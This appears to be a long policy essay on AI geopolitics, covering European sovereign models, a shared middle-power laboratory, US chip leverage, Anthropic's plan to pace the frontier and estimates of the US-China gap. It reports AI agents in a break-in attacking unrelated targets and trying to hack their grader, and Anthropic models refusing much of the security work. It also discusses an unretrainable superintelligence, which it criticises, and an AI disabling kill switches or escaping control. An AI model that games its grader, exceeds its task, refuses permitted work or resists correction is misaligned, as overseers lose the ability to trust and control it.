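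Large 4 is thus roughly level with the best Chinese open models in coding and clearly behind the best American models. Some customers care more about price and performance than about where a model comes from. The German search engine Ecosia, for example, replaced Mistral's models with Chinese ones and reported that its costs halved and overall performance improved. Ecosia evidently faced a trade-off between quality and sovereignty, although Mensch says there is none.

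### What a smaller company can prevent

A supplier's power over its customers depends on what they would lose if it cut them off. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 to a European manufacturer, and the best model that nobody can take away is worth 80. If the American model were withdrawn, the manufacturer would lose 20, whereas it would lose 100 if it had no alternative. A company can supply that alternative without aiming at superintelligence or matching the frontier, as long as its models stay fairly close.

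Chinese open models already provide much of the same protection. During the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work on safety grounds, then switched to an open model from Zhipu. Mistral adds insurance in case Chinese developers stop publishing. Stock also warns that someone could alter a Chinese model to leak a company's secrets. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a buyer would find such tampering difficult to rule out.

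Mistral offers much less protection against a monopoly on superintelligence. If self-improving American systems became worth 1,000 to the manufacturer while its fallback was still worth 80, losing access would leave it 920 worse off. Mistral also trains on American-designed chips, so Washington could make a successor to Large 4 much harder to train by restricting chip sales, though it could not recall Large 4 itself.

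A company can therefore limit what foreign suppliers demand for ordinary uses of AI but still not be a counterweight to a superintelligent rival. To be one, Mistral would need to keep pace with systems that improve themselves, and even the new site would give it too little compute. Mensch told French legislators in May 2026 that Europe had two years to build its own AI infrastructure, and he argues that no European country can do this alone.

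The British government has set up a £500 million fund for AI start-ups, which is less than the estimated cost of training one leading model in 2026. Germany wants to help create at least three leading European AI laboratories by 2030. If each lab trains its own frontier models, they will pay for the same work at least three times and compete for the same chips and people.

### A laboratory shared between countries

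Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries pool their resources. They don't name the members, only calling them "AI bridge powers", their term for middle powers too small to stay at the frontier alone. Most of the computing facilities they list are in the EU, but Abecassis and colleagues also work in several other countries, including Canada, Britain and South Korea, so they probably mean a group wider than the EU.

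The economic case for sharing is strong because training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. Ten equal partners could each pay a tenth of the training cost and then run the model in their own countries. By the proposal's estimate, the G7 members other than the United States had compute equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025. China had the equivalent of 231,000 and the United States 1,079,000. Even if those six countries had shared every chip, they would have had about a third of China's compute and 7 per cent of America's.

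The partners would also save money on training data. Much of it is public, but labels written by experts are expensive, and leading companies generally keep them private. The partners could share the cost of labelling and contribute data from their own institutions and industries. DeepSeek's shortage of good labels suggests this would help.

Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning on Google Scholar as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. Anyone who came from such a country or worked in one qualified, so the 87 may include people who have spent decades in California. Citations also reflect past scientific influence, which is different from knowing how to train a frontier model today. The count shows that talent is not exclusively American or Chinese, but not how many researchers would move.

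Some researchers would join the partnership. Mistral's founders left DeepMind and Meta to start a European company, and the proposal suggests, plausibly, that people uneasy about secretive corporate laboratories would like a public one. But the partnership would have to pay them well, and governments would find it politically awkward to offer even a fraction of the bonuses that Meta reportedly did.

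### Whether the partners could afford it in time

Abecassis and colleagues estimate costs by assuming that past growth will continue, with training costs multiplying by 2.4 each year and hardware costs by 1.9.

| Year | Cost of a leading training run | Cost of a leading compute cluster |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
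| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These prices cover one run and one cluster, and exclude salaries. A developer that wants to remain at the frontier also needs compute for experiments and failed runs, and has to pay again for the next model. The proposal cites higher forecasts, including Amodei's expectation that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If he was right, the partners would already face the costs that the table gives for 2028.

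A group of rich countries could still afford a leading cluster. At the price projected for 2028, ten governments could buy one for about $2 billion each. Meta's forecast capital spending for 2026 is more than five times the cluster's full price. It would be harder for the governments to pay for a replacement soon afterwards, and for the experiments in between.

The proposal depends on the EU's planned AI gigafactories, large data centres for training and running models. It projected that five of them would each have more than 100,000 specialized chips by 2027. If Europe devoted half a million such chips to one project, that project would have ten times the number Liang thought he needed to train on the American scale. But universities and companies expect to use these centres too.

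The EU now plans seven of them, but disagreements over its 2028–2034 budget have also delayed the programme, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* puts the funding for all seven at about €30 billion, or about €4.3 billion each. That is a little below the projected cost of a leading cluster in 2026, but only about half the projected cost in 2027. At the proposal's growth rate, a leading training run would cost almost six times as much after a two-year delay.

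EU leaders discussed AI at an EU summit for the first time in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Mensch told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead but needed speed, funding and close coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). The leaders agreed to return to the subject in February 2027. Even a delay of under three months may matter, because Abecassis and colleagues had warned a year earlier that the opportunity was closing. They want a structure that can decide quickly, and cite as precedents Airbus, the European physics laboratory CERN and the experimental fusion reactor ITER, though ITER is many years behind schedule.

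### Bets on different research

Since the partnership would have less compute than the leaders, Abecassis and colleagues want it to look for methods that need less scale. It would support many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. Some teams might start from the same pre-trained model and develop it in different directions. They particularly favour work on reasoning and reliability, and note that hospitals and banks, for example, must be able to trust systems before using them widely.

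DeepSeek and Mistral have shown that good engineering can partly make up for a shortage of chips. But if the partnership found a much more efficient way to train models, American and Chinese developers would probably copy it and use it with far more compute. Developers protect such methods mainly by keeping them secret, which would be harder if several governments and their companies shared the results.

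Research on reliability is more promising because the partners would benefit even if others copied it. If an American developer adopted a European method for making a model behave predictably, the American model would be safer for everyone. Such research would give the partnership a purpose even if its models remained behind. But the proposal concedes that only competitive frontier models would protect members from being cut off.

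A shared laboratory would have a clear advantage over the other counterweights because no founder would control it, and governments with different interests would find it difficult to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. It would therefore address the concern OpenAI's founders raised about Musk's control better than Meta or DeepSeek can. The proposal leaves open whether the partners would license the models or publish them.

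They would also need American chips for some time. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend investing in domestic semiconductors at the same time. Until that investment produces usable chips, the US government could slow the partnership by refusing to license chip exports. But the United States also relies on other countries to make its chips, which gives those countries some bargaining power.

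### Trading support for access

Forethought recommends that the middle powers use their position in the chip supply chain to bargain for access to frontier AI instead of trying to develop it. It thinks they would struggle to catch up with the United States, but that the United States needs their help to beat China. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories produce the chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. In return for supplies and diplomatic support, the middle powers would ask to buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

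Countries outside the United States and China could strengthen their position by letting American AI companies build data centres on their territory in exchange for guaranteed access to AI. If their businesses used AI widely, the American companies would lose more revenue by cutting them off. They could also buy shares in these companies and invest in factories, robots and batteries, which would become more valuable as AI improved.

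Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI creates economic value when combined with inputs such as factories, suppliers and the knowledge of experienced staff. Most of these are outside the United States, and competition might prevent AI companies from taking most of the profit. Forethought presents this as a hope, and it depends on those inputs remaining scarce. If superintelligence can design and run its own factories, owning existing ones will protect a country less.

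To bargain effectively, a country also needs an alternative. Forethought thinks the only one is China, so the middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States refuses them adequate access. This would be a powerful threat if Washington believed it. But many of these countries depend on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan could hardly protect its autonomy by relying on Beijing. Washington might also make a separate offer to the Netherlands or Japan, which would weaken the others' bargaining position.

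Smaller threats, such as delaying a shipment of equipment or attaching conditions to it, would be more believable. An alternative that didn't mean siding with China would also be more believable. Mistral or a shared laboratory could help, since a country with a decent model of its own can refuse a bad offer for longer. Forethought advises against trying to match the frontier, but its reasoning supports keeping a domestic model good enough to fall back on.

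### Keeping the promise after superintelligence

Suppose the United States agrees. Before superintelligence, it would lose an important source of chips if it broke the promise. It has a reason to keep its word as long as losing cooperation and facing any retaliation would hurt it more than breaking the promise would help. Superintelligence could weaken that reason by enabling the United States to make its own chips and better defend itself against retaliation. It might also increase what the United States would gain by breaking the promise. The agreement could then stop making sense for the United States, even if it made sense to both sides when they signed it.

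Forethought therefore considers kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. That would keep *r* high, but the United States would have to give foreign governments the power to destroy its most valuable machines, and a false alarm could lead them to use it. A superintelligent system might also find and disable the switch, or the system's owner might keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

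The essay's more ambitious plan is to build the promise into the superintelligence. The system would help the United States grow richer but refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought thinks the United States might not be giving up much, if it had no serious wish to control those countries anyway.

But the promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain the system, shut it down, replace it with a stronger one or send soldiers to its data centres. Forethought itself says this would require an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI". Allies would also find the promise hard to verify, because inspecting how developers trained the system would not show whether it could withstand every later attempt to overpower it.

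This conflicts with the human control that both Washington and Beijing say they want. It also conflicts with ordinary caution about AI, since people need to be able to correct a system that turns out to have dangerous aims. A superintelligence that nobody could retrain might keep its promise to France and still make a catastrophic mistake that nobody could stop.

The middle powers would do better to ask for things they can hold before superintelligence arrives. Shares in AI companies and data centres on their own territory are worth more than a promise to be generous later, although neither the shares nor the data centres are completely safe. The June directive would presumably have bound Anthropic wherever its servers were, but a country that hosts a data centre can at least seize the machines. Forethought also suggests pressing early for access to the behavioural rules of AI systems used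 by the American government, and for military AI that obeys international law. These demands are modest enough for the United States to accept while it still needs its allies.

### Adding to the race or restraining it

A third serious contender would leave the leaders less time for safety work. If each contender were equally likely to become ready at any point over two years, a third would cut the leader's average head start from eight months to six. Neither Mistral nor a shared European laboratory is that close yet, so they add little pressure, but they would add more if they succeeded. Forethought also worries that alerting the middle powers to superintelligence could speed up development, and that a world with several strong powers may be more prone to war.

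Supporters reply that these countries could help negotiate restraint. Forethought wants them to demand a pause if the United States seems to be heading for total dominance, and Abecassis and colleagues expect a successful partnership to have more influence over international rules. At the Dublin summit, European Council president António Costa said that experience with the EU's AI Act would help the EU shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The leaders also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about AI's dangers.

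Beijing might be more receptive to such countries than to Amodei because they are not defending a lead. But a pause would give followers time to catch up, so Washington could dismiss a European proposal as self-interested, just as Beijing dismissed Amodei's. Most of what came out of Dublin concerned investment and wider use of AI, so European leaders have yet to show that they would accept slower progress themselves.

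Influence over the chip supply would probably help these countries more than a frontier model would. A country that supplies essential chip-making equipment can make its sales conditional on safety inspections without training a model. A shared laboratory could still contribute researchers who know how to check whether others are keeping an agreement. To be a convincing broker, the laboratory would have to promise in advance to stop at any limit that the United States and China both accepted and allowed others to verify. Abecassis and colleagues commit the partnership to responsible development but do not propose such a promise.

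## Anthropic, the American government and the argument for keeping the lead

Anthropic and the American government make the counterweight argument from the leader's position. They expect a second holder of advanced AI to be worse than the first, so they want to keep it behind. Anthropic adds that a lead gives careful developers time to take precautions, whereas Donald Trump opposes slowing down at all.

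### From a careful company to leading democracies

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says the founders have faced a dilemma from the beginning. If they didn't build powerful AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would get it instead, but building it too fast would be reckless. They decided to build it carefully and show that a careful company could also make money, so that other companies would compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He wrote this account five years after the founding, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it is weaker evidence of the founders' reasons than the emails that OpenAI's founders sent each other in 2015.

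In a November 2026 sequel, quoted at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei gives an example of how this race to the top works. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also denies that racing to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

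For this to work, Anthropic must attract researchers who could work anywhere, but it doesn't have to be first. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point, and adds that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt safer practices. So the founding argument justifies staying near the frontier but not leading. To justify a lead, Anthropic has to point to a rival that its example won't influence, and its leaders believe that China's government is one.

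After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic said that the next summit should make "the need for democracies to keep the lead" a central topic, along with AI's risks and economic effects. In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far too slowly for a technology that already wrote most of the code at major AI companies. The Decoder saw Cold War logic in the essay's foreign policy, under which like-minded democracies would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

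Export controls suit this strategy because they can lengthen the American lead without requiring American companies to develop AI faster. Liang Wenfeng's complaint that DeepSeek lacks compute more than talent suggests the controls have some effect. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei urged policymakers in September 2026 to avoid selling China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission. In the sequel he backed three bills on chips. The same measures would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, so its support for them doesn't show whether fear of China or commercial interest matters more to it.

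### The plan to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

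He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and they used that time for alignment research. Under this policy of pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

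The first of his three steps is to place independent evaluators inside every frontier company, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would come from an organization such as METR, which assesses AI models' abilities and risks. They would have a desk, a badge, a company computer and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable. In a reply reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

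Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR cannot. He is right about the penalties, but evaluators who publish their findings could still embarrass a company about to raise money from the public. They would also let competitors and governments check whether a company had slowed down, and the other two steps depend on such checks.

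In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking competition law, so the American government would have to grant them a waiver. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for these agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei considers a global pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He suggests a less strict measure, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles.

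Satellites could count missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only if China admitted them to its laboratories too. Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

In September Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch it but, as Infobae noted, did not promise to slow down alone. By the end of November it had slowed down a little. It postponed the first main stage of building its next frontier model, pretraining, by at least six weeks, to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces Amodei's announcement, it also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic now bars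 any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei writes that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese companies allows, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) calls this limit the "China clause" in *The Race to What?*. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has also tied any pause to the company's lead over its competitors.

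Suppose the United States leads by *L* months, China keeps to its present speed, and American companies halve theirs. The gap closes by half a month every month, so China draws level after 2*L* months. In that time American companies make *L* months' worth of progress, so slowing down gives them *L* extra months. A different speed would change how long China takes to catch up, but the extra time cannot exceed the lead.

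Estimates of the American lead vary. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, equates a tenfold American advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The United States had only about 4.7 times China's compute, going by the figures in Abecassis and colleagues' proposal. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of time to the lead, that smaller advantage corresponds to 8 to 16 months.

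Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. But by his own estimate of the lead, American companies could rarely gain more than a year by slowing down, even if they were willing to let China catch up. If the lead is six months, they could gain only six months. He therefore needs a longer lead, a slower China or both, which is why he asks for tighter export controls and slower American development in the same essay. ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown might itself slow China, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer American advances to build on.

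Theft would make these estimates much less useful. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If it is, China has some of the best American models and mainly lacks the compute to run and improve them. An American company could then protect the lead better by pausing training to improve its security than by training a stronger model for China to steal. Anthropic gave better security as one reason for its six-week delay.

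The China clause limits the United States as a whole, not any single company. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, Google and OpenAI would probably preserve most of the American lead. Anthropic would lose customers, and perhaps some of its influence over how other companies behave. These losses are real, but they are a normal part of competition, and fear of China doesn't explain why Anthropic should refuse to accept them. Amodei called even the six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

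### The American government's version

A few days before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, but he draws a different conclusion and wants to use part of the American lead for safety. Within three days of the essay, Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express.

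Taken literally, Bessent's statement implies that no reduction in the risk of an accident could justify even a small chance of losing the lead. But a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control might also make everything else irrelevant, whichever country had built it. His statement is therefore a conclusive argument against caution only for people who think such an accident is very unlikely.

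In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) defends Trump's approach. He thinks a country can win either by publishing the open model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. He argues that China already leads in open models, and that requiring developers to be able to recall a faulty model would keep American companies out of that market. This is a fair criticism of the recall rule, which would also benefit Anthropic because it sells closed models. It is a weaker objection to pacing, since American companies could slow down at the frontier and still publish smaller models.

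Others had already proposed that the government build superintelligence itself. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government AGI project in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, and argued that a healthy lead over China would leave room for safety. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A single national project could slow down without losing ground to other American developers. But it would give one government sole control of the technology, which a counterweight is supposed to prevent.

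Amodei has tried to answer part of that concern. In his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that it will make some sacrifice for this principle. But the armed forces still used Claude in the war with Iran, so a developer may have little say in how its government uses a lead. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained in comments quoted by Freedom Bunker that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

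In practice the government has treated the lead as one interest among several. According to NDTV, it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 and held back from tougher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies found to have systematically distilled American models. One reason is that Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. An all-out effort to hold China back could therefore also slow American AI.

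Wiblin thinks there are probably majorities in both parties for restoring and strengthening export controls. Binding limits on American developers would be harder to pass, because Trump could veto them and Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. So Congress is more likely to lengthen the American lead than to require companies to use any of it to slow down.

### Whether any lead would be enough

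Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, now at the research organization GovAI, that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. American policies seemed to her to imply that a larger lead is always better.

In her December 2026 ChinaTalk article, Qian attributes this largely to anxiety. Tests consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people keep finding other reasons to think China is catching up. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to turn that electricity into computing power. They also mention prominent researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Others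 think China's huge stores of data will help it, but Qian replies that Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same internet text, and that raw data is of little use in the later stages of training, where developers now put much of their compute.

She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, answer part of this worry. They recommend extending the United States' lead because it would give the country more time to manage risks and more leverage in international negotiations. Both benefits would grow with the lead, so extending it could be worthwhile even if nobody knew how long a lead was enough. But the extra time is useful only if companies eventually use it to manage risks.

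The American government could set a minimum lead, perhaps the time it would need to notice that China was catching up and get American companies back to full speed. If that took three months and the lead was nine, the companies could slow down until they had given up six months of it. The estimates would be rough, and a nervous government could choose a larger minimum, but it would have to name a figure that others could dispute. Until it does, opponents can reject any slowdown by saying the lead is too small.

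### From better models to military power

Amodei writes that even if Chinese projects avoided accidents, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the argument about military dominance incomplete. He says drones also require minerals, factories, engineers, supply chains and trained military units, and a lead on a benchmark may vanish when the next model comes out. He would be more worried by a specific gap, such as China being able to attack American weapons and infrastructure with software that the United States could neither detect nor counter.

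*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) supplies some of the missing steps in this argument. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang later joined Meta. The paper suggests that advanced AI might find hidden nuclear submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence reliable. Any of these could weaken a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The paper also argues that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation.

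These are possible routes to dominance, but none comes with an estimate of how long it would take. Tracking submarines across an ocean would probably require a large network of sensors as well as clever software, and a country a few months ahead in AI would struggle to build that network before its rival caught up. The argument is much stronger for a country that alone had superintelligence for long enough to use it than for one whose models are six months ahead of its rival's.

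China's manufacturing strength makes Amodei's example harder to assess. If manufacturing capacity decides wars, a Chinese lead in models matters less than he fears. But if China had equally good models and more drone factories, it might be stronger than the United States, so Americans have a reason to want better models. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind America's while putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. A lead in models would protect democracies against that strategy only if they also put their models to military use quickly.

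### Why a rival might strike first

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country hurried to build superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The country might lose control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone, or keep control and gain lasting power over the others. Rivals could hack its training runs or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say that the AI superpowers are already in this position, and that none of them would dare make an outright bid for a monopoly.

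Amodei wants the American lead as breathing space, but a longer lead could make sabotage more attractive to China. Suppose a Chinese attack on American AI would work half the time, and the retaliation would be a fifth as bad for China as American domination. Attacking would then be worthwhile once China put the chance of domination above 40 per cent, and each month added to the American lead would raise that chance. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

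However, governments have often decided against preventive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did. China might find theft more useful than sabotage, since destroying a data centre would end its chance to steal the models trained there. Several companies with many sites would also be harder to disable than a single national project, which would be an obvious target.

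This kind of deterrence is also less dependable than nuclear deterrence. Outsiders can hardly tell one training run from another, so a rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings about what would provoke sabotage, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is happening inside them. Pacing that China could verify would also help, because it would make a sudden American breakthrough less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues also want tight control over AI chips and more domestic production, so they oppose a bid for monopoly but not competition.

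### Whether the leader would stay in control

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less who builds it first.

Amodei answers that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". This is hard to accept because he writes in his own essay that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to Infobae, he attributes Anthropic's incidents partly to imperfect filtering of faulty training environments. He also admits that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models.

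If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better for a careful developer to do it first. But a careful leader's advances also help others build it sooner, including laboratories that Amodei considers less careful. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American progress so closely.

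Being first also gives only temporary protection. If an American company builds a superintelligence safely and a Chinese laboratory builds a similar one six months later without the same precautions, the accident Amodei fears can still happen. The American company would have to use those months to stop the Chinese project, defend against it or help make it safe. Helping would mean sharing safety methods with a rival, which is awkward for a company that wants to keep that rival as far behind as possible. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs about chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

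## How followers keep up, and whether they would overtake a leader that slowed down

Amodei's limit on pacing assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If it partly does, a six-month lead could give America more than six months of extra time. How much more depends on the size of the gap and on what keeps it from growing.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country, and found that the best open models have been four months, or 8 points, behind since January 2026.

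A four-month lag and an 8-point gap don't quite match. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points should take about seven months. The figures disagree because progress comes in steps. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten five months earlier. Three days after K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. That put K2.6 nearly 8 points behind, although its lag was still only about five months. K2.6's score is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159.

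All these gaps measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. The catch-up premise is about the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast. The two gaps are equal only if the follower improves as much over the next few months as the leader did over the last few.

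Tests of hacking ability bear more directly on security. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months before, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI also ran it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tests to them.

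In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so open models seem to have been catching up in hacking. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It was the best open model so far but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* puts that margin at about six months.

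| Comparison | Gap | Capability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | General |
| Epoch AI: open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | General |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 and closed models, short tasks | 4 months | Separate hacking skills |
| AISI: GLM-5.2 and closed models, simulated networks | Almost 7 months | Long attacks without human help |
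| CFR, on the joint test of Kimi K3 | About 6 months | Hacking |

Gaps in score can give a very different impression from gaps in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent. On Epoch AI's index, a difference of 2.7 per cent near the top would be about 4 points, or three or four months of progress. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a wider gap, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scoring 47, after a change in the tests that hurt the Chinese models slightly.

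Benchmarks also miss some of the American lead. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the measured gap. A model trained mainly on another model's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run, which may matter as much to a country as the quality of each copy.

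### How followers draft

Followers progress more cheaply because a leader has gone first. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride close behind a rival to reduce air resistance.

Followers benefit partly from knowing that an idea works. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason in steps, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and from limited public information. Followers can skip the leader's failed experiments and start with the one that succeeded. This also applies when a leader proves that a cheaper training method works at full scale.

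But followers can't copy everything. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently have a lot to work out themselves. Leaders copy followers too, which is especially easy when a follower publishes its models and methods, as DeepSeek does.

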